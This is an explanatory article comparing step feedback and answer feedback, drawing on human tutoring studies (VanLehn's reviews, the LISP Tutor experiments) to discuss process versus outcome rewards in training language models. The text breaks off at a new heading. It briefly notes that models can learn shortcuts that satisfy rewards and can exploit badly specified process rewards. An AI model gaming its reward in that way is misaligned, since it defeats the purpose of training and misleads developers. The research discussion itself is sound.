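# Feedback on steps or on answers: what research on human learning suggests for training AI systems

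## Feedback on steps and feedback on answers, in people and in models

A teacher marking a child's work on the problem 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __ can check only whether the answer is 9, or can check each step the child took. People who train language models, the AI systems that produce text, can likewise score only a model's final answer, called outcome supervision, or score the individual steps of its solution, called process supervision. For human learners, the plainer names are answer feedback and step feedback. Education researchers were comparing the two long before AI researchers were, so the human studies are a natural place to look for guidance on training AI. How much of that guidance carries over depends on why each kind of feedback works.

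Many primary-school children get this equation wrong. They tend to read the equal sign as a signal to work something out, rather than a sign that the two sides are equal. Three hypothetical children might answer it in different ways. Ana adds all the numbers and writes 15. Ben knows that the two sides have to match, but he makes a mistake adding up the left side and gets 11, then takes away 3 and writes 8. Cara writes 9, but her rule is to add the two numbers just before the equal sign. Her rule works here only because the 3 at the start of the left side also appears on the right. On 3 + 4 + 5 = 5 + __ it would give her 9 again, but the correct answer is 7.

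| Child | Work | If the teacher checks the answer | If the teacher checks the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 + 4 + 5 + 3 = 15 | Wrong | The 3 on the right does not belong in the sum |
| Ben | 3 + 4 + 5 = 11, then 11 − 3 = 8 | Wrong | The method is right, the addition is wrong |
| Cara | "Add the two numbers before the equal sign": 4 + 5 = 9 | Right | The sum is right, the rule is wrong |

With answer feedback, Ana and Ben get the same verdict, though Ana has misunderstood equations and Ben has miscounted. Cara is praised, although the rule she used will soon fail her. Step feedback separates the three, provided the teacher can see the faulty step. If Cara writes only "4 + 5 = 9", the page shows no error, and a child who understood the problem could write the same line after crossing out the 3 on both sides. The teacher has to ask Cara how she chose those two numbers. In *The Effects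 of Feedback During Exploration Depend on Prior Knowledge*, Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2012) did this with similar equations. Some children reported how they had solved each one, and an experimenter judged the method. This is strategy feedback, a verdict on the method regardless of the answer. Training models raises the same difficulty, since a reward for steps can only cover the steps that a model writes down.

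### Flagging a step, supplying it, explaining it

"Step feedback" often combines three things that a teacher can do separately. Ben's teacher can say which step is wrong (the first sum), give the correct step (3 + 4 + 5 is 12), or explain the error (he counted the 5 as a 4). The choice hardly matters for Ben, who will probably fix the sum as soon as he looks at it again. But if Ana learns only that her sum is wrong, she won't know what to do instead, and the correct step helps her only with this equation. An explanation of what the equal sign means would help her with every later equation too.

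Some tutoring programs keep these apart. *What Do Students Do When Using a Step-Based Tutoring System?* (Ranganathan, VanLehn and Van de Sande, 2014) describes Andes, a program for physics exercises. Each line a student enters turns green if it is right and red if it is wrong, and the color shows nothing more. Students can also ask for hints, which run from general to specific. The last, the "bottom-out hint", states what to enter next. One student entered "d = 2.50 m" for the displacement of a crate, and the line turned red, with a short message that d was undefined. The student's attempt at a definition also turned red. An explanation appeared only after the student clicked the hint button. It stated that variables need a definition before they go into an equation, and that vectors need a different tool from ordinary quantities. Ranganathan and colleagues call such a program step-based,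 in contrast to answer-based programs, where students enter only the final answer.

A human tutor usually does all three, and also prompts the student to work out the next step alone, so when tutoring works, it is hard to tell which part helped. Even a controlled experiment can mix the parts by accident. In an earlier study by Fyfe, Rittle-Johnson and a colleague, feedback on answers included the correct answer, while feedback on strategies told children only whether their strategy was right. Any difference between the groups might have come from that extra information. In their second experiment, the researchers withheld the correct answer from everyone.

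### What a model receives

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters, typically billions of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each possible next token is. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the loop: the model writes solutions, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that solutions with good scores become more likely and solutions with bad scores less likely. The heart of the adjustment is one line:

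$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to token a after the text s. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely. Ψ is the score. A positive score makes the token more likely next time, and a negative score makes it less likely. The formula has no term for the reason a token received its score.

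Sometimes the score comes from a simple program that compares the final answer with an answer key. Otherwise developers use a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions. An outcome reward model learns from solutions labelled by whether the final answer was right, and a process reward model learns from solutions with a label on each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that is false or that has to be undone before the right answer is in reach. They treated every step before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Under this rule both of Ben's lines are incorrect, even though 11 − 3 is 8. Other schemes judge each step by itself. Lambert describes one that labels correct steps 1, neutral steps 0 and incorrect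 steps −1.

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, set the two kinds of reward side by side. In slightly simplified notation, let a solution to problem x have steps z₁ to z_T, and let r_t be the reward at step t. Outcome supervision gives a reward at the last step only:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the final answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

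Process supervision gives one at every step, where m is the score from a process reward model that has read the problem and the solution so far:

$$r_t = m(x, z_1, \dots, z_t) \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, T$$

Suppose a model attempts the equation three times and produces Ana's, Ben's and Cara's solutions. The training method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The outcome rewards are 0, 0 and 1, so the average is one third and the differences are −⅓, −⅓ and +⅔. The method also divides these differences by the spread of the rewards, which changes their sizes but not their signs. Under outcome supervision, every token in a solution gets that solution's value. The update therefore makes Cara's rule more likely and all of Ben's work less likely, including his sound idea of taking away the 3. Under process supervision, each token gets the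 sum of the normalized scores for its own step and the steps after it. This feedback is more detailed, but an early step can still be penalized for mistakes in later ones.

Cara's rule may work on one problem, but it will start to fail if the model trains on enough varied equations. The shortcuts to worry about are the ones that keep working across the whole training set. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) lists memorized patterns and surface cues among them.

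Credit assignment means working out which steps caused a success or a failure. Outcome rewards leave this to the learner, but they are easy to collect when a program can check the answer. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), process rewards are harder to collect and easier for a model to exploit if their designers specify them badly.

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a stylized calculation of how much it helps to know where an error is. Suppose a solution takes five steps with ten options at each, and only one of the 100,000 possible sequences is right. A learner who finds out only that an attempt failed may have to try nearly all of them. If the feedback locates the first wrong step, the learner needs at most ten tries per step, or 50 in all. If it also supplies the correct step, the learner needs about five tries. Most of the reduction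 comes from flagging the error, which is encouraging for process rewards, since they flag errors. But the imagined learner guesses blindly and faces a single problem, so an explanation has no value because there is no later problem to use it on.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives a more favorable result for outcome supervision. It proves that learning from total scores need not be much harder than learning from step scores, because the extra data required grows as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially. Similarly, someone could work out the price of bread from receipts that show only totals, if the receipts were varied enough. The proof requires a similar kind of variety, in that the recorded attempts must already cover the steps a good solution would use. This result is compatible with the calculation by Zhang and colleagues, because the learner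 there has only failures, all alike, and so has no differing totals to compare.

Zhang and colleagues stress that neither kind of reward can show why a solution fails or how to fix it. They add written critiques to the numbers, in three versions: a verdict alone, a verdict with the correct answer, and a step-by-step assessment. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) also describes training models on written comments, and notes that reinforcement learning for reasoning typically relies on a single number. A process reward is therefore much closer to the red and green feedback in Andes than to feedback from a human tutor.

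### Why AI researchers look to human learning

Part of the reason is that step labels are expensive. Skilled people have to read solutions line by line, and developers would like to know beforehand whether the labels are worth buying. Teachers have long faced a similar question.

The AI papers make this comparison themselves, with varying care. Jia and colleagues remark in passing that process supervision matches how people often learn and teach, while outcome supervision resembles learning a game, where nobody comments on each move. They cite no study of learners. Uesato and colleagues argue with the human reader in mind that, in a classroom, an answer without an understandable explanation can confuse more than it explains. Solutions with wrong answers are also easy to filter out, but a right answer with bad reasoning behind it, as in Cara's case, is much harder to catch.

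Others borrow teaching methods directly. *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) discusses scaffolding, the support that a teacher gives a learner during a task, and traces it to the "zone of proximal development", usually understood as the range of tasks that a learner can manage with help but not alone. One training method it discusses adds hints of varying length to a problem so that the model succeeds about half the time. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), a teacher model writes guidance for a student model and revises it after seeing where the student fails. For mathematics, the hints reveal part of a reference solution. Using the same term for people and models does not show that scaffolding helps both for the same reason. If it helps people because they can hold only a little in mind at once, it will help a model for that reason only if the model has a similar limit.

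### Terms from the human studies

Experiments on human learning usually compare the average scores of two groups. Because tests use different scales, researchers convert the difference into an effect size, d, by dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread. If one class averages 70, another averages 65, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. With bell-shaped scores, the average student in the higher-scoring class would outscore about 69% of the other class.

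The timing and content of a test matter as much as the size of the difference it measures. A child may do well during practice partly because of the feedback. A retention test is given later, without feedback. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson, for example, tested children in their classrooms about two weeks after the tutoring session. Transfer means success on new problems. For a child who has practised on 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __, the equation 7 + 2 + 6 = 7 + __ tests near transfer, because the same solution structure works with new numbers. The equation 2 × __ = 3 + 7 tests far transfer, because the equal sign means the same thing but the child has to find the answer in a different way.

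Help can also come before a learner makes any mistake. A worked example is a problem shown with its full solution, step by step: 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, so 3 + __ = 12, so the blank is 12 − 3 = 9. Psychologists often explain the value of worked examples by pointing to the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and use at once. According to cognitive load theory, which *Reconciling Different Theories of Learning with an Agent-based Model of Procedural Learning* (2024) summarizes, people learn best when a task keeps the mental load manageable. A beginner solving the equation alone has to keep the 12 in mind while working out what to do with it. With the worked example, she can spend that effort on understanding why the 3 is subtracted.

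## Reviews of tutoring programs that check steps or only answers

Much of the human evidence on step feedback comes from tutoring programs. Some check only a student's final answer, while others, such as Andes, check every line. In 2011 the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn reviewed the experiments on such programs and on human tutors, and sorted them by how much reasoning a student does between chances for feedback.

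A problem from VanLehn's lecture *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* shows how these programs differ. ("ITS" stands for intelligent tutoring systems, programs that help while a student is still working on a problem.) In a basket of apples, 40% have worms and 25% are rotten inside, independently of each other. A student has to find the chance that an apple picked at random has a worm but no rot. She needs to see that both conditions must hold, write that in symbols, remember that the probabilities of independent events multiply, work out that 75% of the apples have no rot, and multiply 0.4 by 0.75 to get 0.3. Suppose she drops the "no" when she writes the symbols and gets 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

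An answer-based program receives only the 0.1, so it can report that the answer is wrong but can't locate the mistake in her working. A step-based program has her enter each line, so it can flag the faulty symbols as soon as she types them. A substep-based program can also hold a typed conversation about the reasoning inside a step, such as whether the problem calls for an "and" or an "or". A human tutor can intervene at any point. The tutor in the lecture's example responds to the faulty line with "Almost" and tells the student to check the word "rot".

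VanLehn calls the idea under test the interaction granularity hypothesis. It holds that the fewer inferences a student makes between interactions, the more she learns. One reason is that a mistake is easier to find in a short chain of reasoning. Hints should also work better when the program checks each step, because a hint only has to get the student to the next step. In a program that checks only answers, she may follow a hint for an inference or two and then get stuck again, still far from an answer.

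The hypothesis fitted what most researchers already believed. They expected gains of about 0.3 standard deviations from answer-based programs, 1.0 from intelligent tutoring systems and 2.0 from human tutors. The last figure came from a 1984 article by Benjamin Bloom and was based on weak evidence. Kulik and Fletcher (2016) point out in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that Bloom relied on two studies by his graduate students, in which the tutored students also followed a "mastery learning" program. That program raised scores by 1.2 standard deviations without tutors, so the tutors added 0.8.

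### The 2011 results

VanLehn compared each type of tutoring with "no tutoring", meaning instruction that covers the same content without a tutor.

| Type of tutoring | Number of comparisons with no tutoring | Average effect (d) | Share statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Step-based | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Substep-based | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Human | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |

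The average effect of human tutoring was far below 2.0, and step-based programs were nearly as effective as human tutors. Substep-based programs had a much smaller average effect than step-based ones, which is surprising because they interact with students in finer detail.

VanLehn found only two experiments that compared step feedback with answer feedback among similar students. They favored step-based tutoring by an average effect size of 0.40, but only one of the two results was statistically reliable.

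It is tempting to use the larger body of evidence instead, and to conclude that checking steps is worth 0.76 − 0.31 = 0.45. That happens to be close to 0.40. But the same subtraction goes badly wrong for most of the other pairs that VanLehn lists:

| Comparison | Difference between the averages above | Average in direct comparisons | Number of direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-based over answer-based | 0.45 | 0.40 | 2 |
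| Substep-based over answer-based | 0.09 | 0.32 | 6 |
| Human over answer-based | 0.48 | −0.04 | 1 |
| Substep-based over step-based | −0.36 | 0.16 | 11 |
| Human over step-based | 0.03 | 0.21 | 10 |
| Human over substep-based | 0.39 | −0.12 | 5 |

Some of the direct averages are unreliable because they come from so few experiments. Still, the direct average in the row with the most comparisons has the opposite sign from the subtraction. The agreement in the first row may well be due to chance.

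Subtracting one average from the other doesn't give a valid comparison because they come from different bodies of research. The 0.31 for answer-based programs comes from a review published in 1991, while students were using Andes in the 2000s. The subjects also differ, since many answer-based programs teach short tasks, such as translating a word, that have no steps to check.

The choice of test matters even more. Kulik and Fletcher found that intelligent tutoring systems raised scores by 0.73 on average when researchers or teachers wrote the test for the study, and by 0.13 on standardized tests. The gap also appears within single studies, where the program is the same for both kinds of test. Students who used an early algebra tutor gained 0.99 on a test written to match the program and 0.36 on standardized tests, a difference of 0.63, which is larger than the supposed advantage of step feedback.

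The result also depends on what the comparison students do. In most evaluations they attend ordinary lessons, but in six that Kulik and Fletcher set apart, they studied material taken from the tutoring program itself, such as its explanations printed as text. The typical effect in those six was only 0.24, compared with 0.66 in evaluations against ordinary lessons. All six tested substep-based programs. VanLehn's average for substep-based programs included studies of this kind, which probably explains why it was only 0.40. When Kulik and Fletcher counted only evaluations against ordinary lessons, step-based programs averaged 0.60 and substep-based programs 0.63.

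A tutor may also teach material that the other students never see. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, a summary by a center for research on learning, describes an experiment by Reif and Scott with three groups of 15 physics students. Students who did their homework with a step-based program finished 1.01 standard deviations ahead of those who did it as usual, and those with human tutors finished 1.31 ahead. But the program and the tutors both taught a particular problem-solving method, which the textbook and lectures may not have covered. This extra content could account for much of the gain.

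Two step-by-step programs can differ just as widely in their effects. VanLehn's lecture describes an experiment with Pyrenees, which makes students follow a general procedure: choose an unknown quantity, pick a principle that contains it, write the equation, and repeat for any new unknowns. In probability, Pyrenees students outscored Andes students by 1.17. Both groups then studied physics with Andes, and the Pyrenees group again scored higher, by 1.28. A single program's effect can also change over time. Kulik and Fletcher report that Andes raised exam scores at the US Naval Academy by 0.21 in its first year and by an average of 0.57 in later years, after its developers had added problems and fixed bugs.

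### How well the programs work in schools

Reviewers disagree about whether intelligent tutoring systems help much in ordinary schools. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013), combined 26 reports on school mathematics and found almost no advantage over regular lessons, with average effect sizes from 0.01 to 0.09. Kulik and Fletcher found an average effect size of 0.40 in 18 evaluations of school mathematics.

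The type of test used explains a good part of this. Among those 18 evaluations, the average was 0.72 in those with only tests written for the study and 0.10 in those with only standardized tests. Kulik and Fletcher also object that Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper included several programs that check only answers, and comparisons between groups that differed substantially at the start. An average that mixes answer-based with step-based programs is little help in choosing between them.

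In the earlier review, programs did better in studies shorter than a school year (0.26) than in longer ones (−0.01). They also seemed to do worse with low achievers than with students in general, although only three studies covered low achievers and the difference disappeared under one of the two statistical models. Reports in peer-reviewed journals averaged 0.30 and other reports −0.01, so the journal reports alone would make the programs look too effective.

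Neither kind of test is clearly more trustworthy, because a standardized test may miss the skills that a program teaches, and a test written by the program's developers may exaggerate its benefits. Kulik and Fletcher recommend using both. The safest reading is that students who use step-based programs often get much better at the tasks they practice, but that the benefit is small on tests that are less like that practice.

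### Finer feedback than steps adds little

If feedback on steps is better than feedback on answers, feedback on the reasoning within a step might be even better. Researchers have tested this second idea more often, and with better controls, than the first.

When a student makes a conceptual error in Andes, the program shows a short explanatory text. A modified version, Andes-Atlas, replaces the text with a dialogue. For example, it asks what acceleration is a change in, instead of stating that acceleration is change in velocity. In the first study, students who used the dialogue did better, but the researchers had not properly matched the content of the two versions. There were three further studies, with 26, 21 and 12 students. Two found no reliable difference. In the other, the dialogue group did somewhat worse (d = 0.34), but the difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical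 significance.

*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven larger experiments, called the Why2 experiments after the software. One question asked students whether a light car or a massive truck feels the greater force in a head-on collision. (The forces are equal, but the car's motion changes more.) Students typed an explanation, received help with it, and then read a model answer. The help came from a human tutor over typed chat, one of two dialogue programs, or a series of short written lessons.

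The researchers tried to keep the content constant. Both programs covered the same list of points and misconceptions, and the written lessons were one program's dialogues turned into plain text. The researchers also instructed the human tutors to cover the same points. In a statistical comparison of wording, what the tutors typed was about as similar to the other versions as the two programs were to each other.

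In the first two experiments, the four groups learned about equally well. According to LearnLab, all of them finished roughly one standard deviation ahead of students who had only read a textbook. The tie surprised the researchers, and they ran more experiments with different students, different numbers of problems, and tests of retention and far transfer. They got the same result in every experiment but one.

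In his lecture, VanLehn counts the written lessons as step-based tutoring, which seems generous. In the first experiment, at least, the software did not check students' explanations. It showed everyone the same lessons, which covered every mistake the researchers expected, and students had to work out which mistakes they had made. The experiment is good evidence that reading a relevant explanation after an attempt can work as well as discussing it, but it is weaker evidence about step feedback, because nobody in that group was told whether a step was correct.

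Experiments by Evens and Michael, which LearnLab also describes, come closer to a fair test. Medical students predicted whether a faulty pacemaker would make quantities such as heart rate rise, fall or stay the same. One program responded to each wrong prediction with a short text, and another opened a typed dialogue about it. Students learned about as much from either program as from expert human tutors, and more than from reading alone.

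VanLehn calls this pattern the interaction plateau. Learning improves as feedback moves from answers to steps, then levels off. LearnLab attributes the plateau to good instructors placing steps close enough together that most students can get from one to the next, at least after some practice.

The one exception in the Why2 experiments fits this explanation. Human tutoring had a large advantage over the written lessons when students who had never taken college physics used material written for students who had. The advantage disappeared when the researchers rewrote the material for beginners. Students gain little from reading an explanation they can't follow, but a tutor can put it in simpler terms. How fine-grained feedback should be therefore depends on what the learner already knows.

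The plateau may not be perfectly flat. In VanLehn's eleven comparisons of substep-based with step-based tutoring, substep-based tutoring was ahead by 0.16 on average, although none of the differences was statistically reliable. Human tutors were ahead of step-based programs by 0.21, and three of the ten comparisons were reliable. Experiments with 12 or 21 students could easily miss effects of this size. LearnLab also concedes that the studies it cites were not designed to test for a plateau, so its sorting of them into levels of interaction can look forced.

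The plateau may also reflect how tutors behave. VanLehn reports in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* that tutors rarely ask questions that would reveal the exact misconception behind an error, although in principle they could find it. When researchers told tutors what a student had misunderstood, the tutors typically didn't teach differently or better. They mostly taught the correct material again, which a program can do just as well. Students also rarely take the initiative. In 28 hours of typed tutoring, medical students did so only 146 times, and more than a third of those were just to check that they were right or had understood the tutor.

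Students can learn much more from the same fine-grained interaction when a program uses it better. Cordillera, a physics program that teaches through dialogue, repeatedly chooses between explaining a point and asking the student for it. VanLehn's group used reinforcement learning to improve these choices, with students' learning gains as the reward. Students who used the improved version learned 0.84 standard deviations more than students whose program chose at random.

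### What the feedback tells the learner

The content of feedback matters as well as the size of the steps. A program can report that something is wrong, give the correct version, or explain the error. Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen (2015) compared these options in *Effects of Feedback in a Computer-Based Learning Environment on Students' Learning Outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 70 effects from 40 studies. The average effect was 0.05 for feedback on whether an answer was right or wrong, 0.32 for feedback that gave the correct answer, and 0.49 for feedback with an explanation or similar help. The advantage of explanations was greater when students had to do more than recall facts.

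These averages also come from different studies, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide. Still, the averages complicate the case for step feedback. Step-based programs usually give hints and explanations as well as marking steps right or wrong, and some of their success probably comes from that extra help. The two direct comparisons that favored step-based tutoring by 0.40 can't show how much marking the steps would have helped on its own.

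A process reward contains only a verdict, so results from tutoring programs that also explain errors may make process rewards look more promising than they are. But a bare verdict might help a model much more than 0.05 suggests. A student who learns that an answer is wrong may never try that problem again, whereas a model in reinforcement learning can attempt the same problem many times, and the training algorithm uses every verdict to adjust it.

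Feedback can also do harm. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi, covered 607 effects from schools, workplaces and laboratories. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 on average, but more than a third of the effects were negative. Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback tends to fail when it draws people's attention away from the task and toward themselves. Even praise can do this, and according to VanLehn, its average effect in their data was slightly negative. This harm comes from how people react to being judged, so it gives little reason to expect that rewards would harm a model in the same way.

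Human tutors seem to allow for such reactions. VanLehn cites one analysis in which tutors openly acknowledged only 24% of students' errors. They often paused or asked a question instead, which spared the student some embarrassment and gave her a chance to find the mistake herself. A program that flags every wrong step immediately takes that chance away. Researchers ran experiments with the LISP Tutor, which teaches programming, to test whether students learn less as a result.

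## The LISP Tutor experiments on when step feedback is given

John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University began building the LISP Tutor in 1983. It teaches LISP, a programming language that works mainly with lists, but Anderson's main aim was to test ACT*, a theory of how people acquire skills. ACT* treats a skill as a large set of small if-then rules. An example is "If the goal is to get the second item of a list, then take the first item of the list's tail" (the tail is everything after the first item).

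In *Cognitive Tutors* (1995), Anderson, Corbett and colleagues explain how the program uses such rules. The program contains correct rules that can solve each exercise and faulty rules that reproduce common mistakes. Whenever a student types a symbol, the program looks for a rule that would have produced it at that point. If it finds a correct rule, it doesn't interrupt. If it finds a faulty one, it shows a message about that mistake. In one exercise, students build a list of numbers by adding each new number to the front. A student who has the list (8) and wants to add 7 might use the function "list", which would give (7 (8)), a list inside a list. The program displays this result next to the one she needs, (7 8), and suggests trying another function. In the standard version, it also deletes the mistake, and she can't continue until she types something correct.

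This kind of checking can reject steps that would have worked. In the same exercise, a student might start a counter at 1 and count up, which could lead to a working program. The tutor stops her because the exercise is meant to give practice in counting down. Later versions ran any finished code they didn't recognize and accepted it if it worked. Only about 5% of the unrecognized solutions worked, so the rules seem to have covered most of the good solutions that students found.

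ACT* gave Anderson a reason to correct mistakes immediately. According to the theory, a student forms a new rule from her memory of the steps she took, and she needs all the relevant steps in working memory at the same time. If she learns of a mistake only after ten more steps, she has to connect the correction to a long stretch of work that she may have partly forgotten. In machine learning terms, delay makes credit assignment harder because her memory is limited.

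### Four versions of the tutor

Corbett and Anderson (1990), in *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program with the Lisp Tutor*, tested the prediction in a programming class. Each of 55 students used one of four versions of the program for the first two lessons, which contained 20 exercises:

- **Immediate correction** was the standard version.
- **Errors flagged** put a mistake in bold type as soon as the student made it. She could fix it, ask for an explanation or carry on.
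- **Feedback on request** left the student alone until she asked for a check. The program then showed the standard message for the first mistake it found.
- **No tutor** gave no help with the steps. Students could run their code to see what it did, and if they still had no working solution after at least five tries, they could give up and see a correct one.

Students in the last group knew whether their program worked, but they were not told which step was wrong. They in effect received answer feedback, so this is a rare direct comparison of step and answer feedback on the same exercises.

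| Version | Post-test score | Minutes per exercise | Steepness of the link between ability and score | Students' rating of how well they had learned (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate correction | 55% | 4.6 | 0.68 | 5.4 |
| Errors flagged | 75% | 3.9 | 0.97 | 4.6 |
| Feedback on request | 75% | 4.5 | 0.88 | 5.4 |
| No tutor | 70% | 4.5 | 1.27 | 5.8 |

Neither the test scores nor the completion times differed reliably. The 20-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference because each group had only a dozen or so students, and absences and dropouts had left the groups poorly matched. The gap narrowed when Corbett and Anderson adjusted for ability, using the students' scores on four later tests in the course. An experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate advantage for any of the versions. Still, the group that ACT* predicted would do best had the lowest score, so the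 results don't support the theory.

Immediate correction did change how students worked. When an exercise called for a rule they hadn't used before in the lesson, students who got it typed the right symbol 83% of the time, compared with about 60% in the other groups. They also took longer. Corbett and Anderson suspect the students were being cautious because the program reacted so strongly to each mistake. The immediate-correction version also forced students to write code strictly from top to bottom and left to right, while the other groups could type and edit in any order, so the groups differed in more than the timing of feedback.

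Ability mattered more when students had less help. Post-test scores rose almost twice as steeply with ability when students had no tutor as when they received immediate correction. This is consistent with the tutor mostly helping students who would otherwise get stuck, and it means that a class average can hide who benefits.

The students were poor judges of their own learning. Those without a tutor found the exercises easiest and rated their learning highest, although only the error-flagging group's rating was reliably lower. Their ratings were only weakly related to their scores. Students who received immediate feedback judged themselves more accurately, presumably because the program had shown them each mistake.

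Only 3 of the 11 students who had to ask for feedback ever asked the program to check their code. The psychologist Ken Koedinger points out in the Learning Agency's *A Conversation with Ken Koedinger on Metacognition and the Importance of Feedback* that beginners are not very good at monitoring their own learning. They may therefore not notice when they need a check. Students whose errors appeared in bold were passive too, in that they fixed 58% of their errors immediately even though they were free to carry on.

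### Faster practice, equal test scores

Corbett and Anderson (2001), in *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring*, compared the same four kinds of feedback in a later program, the ACT Programming Tutor. This time, students with immediate correction finished the exercises fastest. Test scores did not differ among the three groups that had a tutor, and students again showed little preference among the versions.

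Anderson and colleagues report a comparison of the four versions over five lessons, the last of which covered difficult material. Students averaged 55% on the tests with immediate correction, 55% with flagged errors and 58% with feedback on request. Those who could find out only whether their whole solution was correct averaged 43%, reliably less than each of the other groups. They also took about three times as long as the immediate-correction group to finish the exercises.

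For students who had step feedback, its timing affected how long they practiced but had no visible effect on what they could do afterward. Having step feedback at all made a larger difference. But the students with answer feedback had also failed to solve a quarter of the exercises, while the tutored students had solved them all. Anderson and colleagues think this explains the lower scores, and that the group might have caught up if it had spent enough time to find the missing solutions. In the 1990 experiment, where most students could solve the exercises unaided, those with answer feedback did about as well as the others.

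Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from outcome rewards on a problem it never solves, but process rewards can still score its better failed attempts higher than its worse ones.

The results for explanations were much like those for timing. In another experiment with the LISP Tutor, some students saw an explanation of each error and others were told only that they had made one. Students who saw explanations corrected 65% of errors at the first try, compared with 38% for those who didn't. Yet the two groups' scores did not differ reliably on a quiz straight after the exercises (90% and 91%) or on the final exam (76% and 80%).

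Jean McKendree at first found no lasting benefit from explanations in a geometry program either. She then rewrote the messages to fit the specific difficulties in each problem, and students who saw the new ones progressed faster and did better at the end. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the number of exercises explains the difference from the LISP results. LISP students worked until they had reached a high standard, so better feedback could only get them there sooner. Geometry students worked through a fixed set of problems, and some of those without explanations still had their misunderstandings when they finished. Better feedback may therefore raise scores when the amount of practice is fixed, but only save time when students practice until they reach a set standard.

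Anderson revised the theory to fit such results. In its successor, ACT-R, a student forms rules by examining the finished solution. It no longer matters when she corrected a step, as long as the final program contains the correct step and she understands why it is there. Anderson and colleagues still recommend immediate feedback, but mainly because it saves time that students would spend on wrong paths.

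### When immediate correction gets in the way

Saving that time may have a drawback. In *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback*, Schooler and Anderson (1990) taught beginners a few LISP functions one day and tested them the next day without feedback from the tutor. During training, some received feedback at the first wrong symbol, and others only after completing a solution.

In the first experiment, immediate feedback cut training time by about 40% and made no difference to test performance. But the delayed group had little chance to look for mistakes, because feedback appeared as soon as they filled in the last blank, and they caught only 7% of their errors themselves. In the second experiment, with 32 people, the delayed group pressed a key when they were satisfied with their solution, and they caught 37%. On the test, they made 22 errors on average, against 45 for the immediate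 group, and finished in a third less time. In a third experiment, with another 32 people, the delayed group again made about half as many errors, 18 against 34.

These results are hard to reconcile with the equal test scores in the larger LISP Tutor studies. One difference is that Schooler and Anderson's participants worked on each problem until they solved it, so the researchers counted mistakes along the way, whereas the other tests counted correct answers. A student who makes more mistakes but eventually fixes them would do worse only on the first measure. The delayed group had also had more practice in editing code. To allow for this, Schooler and Anderson looked at people's first steps alone, where editing should matter less. The delayed group took longer over these steps and made somewhat fewer errors, but the difference in errors was not reliable. The training exercises also took about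 half an hour, so we can't tell from these experiments how long the benefit would last in a full course.

The recorded thoughts of one participant, RM, suggest how feedback might do harm. He wanted the second item of a list and had a sound plan: take the tail, then the head (the first item). LISP works from the inside of an expression outward, so he had to type the two functions in reverse order, but he forgot this. When he typed "tail", the program prompted him for "head" instead. He complied without knowing why, and then couldn't think what to do next, although "tail" had been in his plan a minute earlier. When the program prompted him for "tail", he complied again: "since it wants tail, I'll give it tail." He saw how the expression worked only when all of it was on the screen. After that he used the method several times without error.

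Schooler and Anderson think that reading the message pushed the plan out of RM's working memory. So limited memory, originally a reason for immediate feedback, can also be a reason against it. Which effect is stronger may depend on the task. In an earlier experiment by Lewis and Anderson, players of an adventure game had to remember a sequence of moves. Players given immediate feedback chose better moves afterward, while those given delayed feedback were better at noticing errors. LISP students have less to remember because their finished program stays in front of them.

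Mathan and Koedinger reject some researchers' conclusion that tutors should simply wait before giving feedback. They argue that what matters is which behavior the tutor treats as correct. A tutor that aims at flawless performance steps in at any error, while one that aims at an "intelligent novice" lets students make reasonable mistakes and then guides them in finding and fixing them.

In *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues describe how Mathan and Koedinger tested this with spreadsheets. The learners were temporary office workers. In one task, they wrote a formula that multiplied a fixed hourly wage by the hours worked, and copied it down a column. Unless the formula fixes the wage's position, each copy refers to a cell one row lower than the last, and the second row shows earnings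 of $6,000 instead of $300. One version of the tutor corrected the formula as soon as the learner entered it. The other waited until the learner had copied it and could see the obviously wrong result, then helped them find the mistake.

After nearly three hours of instruction, learners who had repaired their own errors scored 88% on problems like those they had practiced, and the others scored 79%. On a later transfer test, the scores were 74% and 60%. But the first group had received a different kind of help as well as later feedback, and Koedinger and colleagues doubt that delay alone would have produced the benefit. They also caution that errors are easy to notice in this task, and that the approach may not work where errors are harder to spot or understand.

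There is little reason to fear that a mistake will persist because a student was allowed to finish it. According to Metcalfe and colleagues (2024), studies have largely found that people remember a correct answer better if they first made an error, as long as someone then corrects them.

### Learning to depend on feedback

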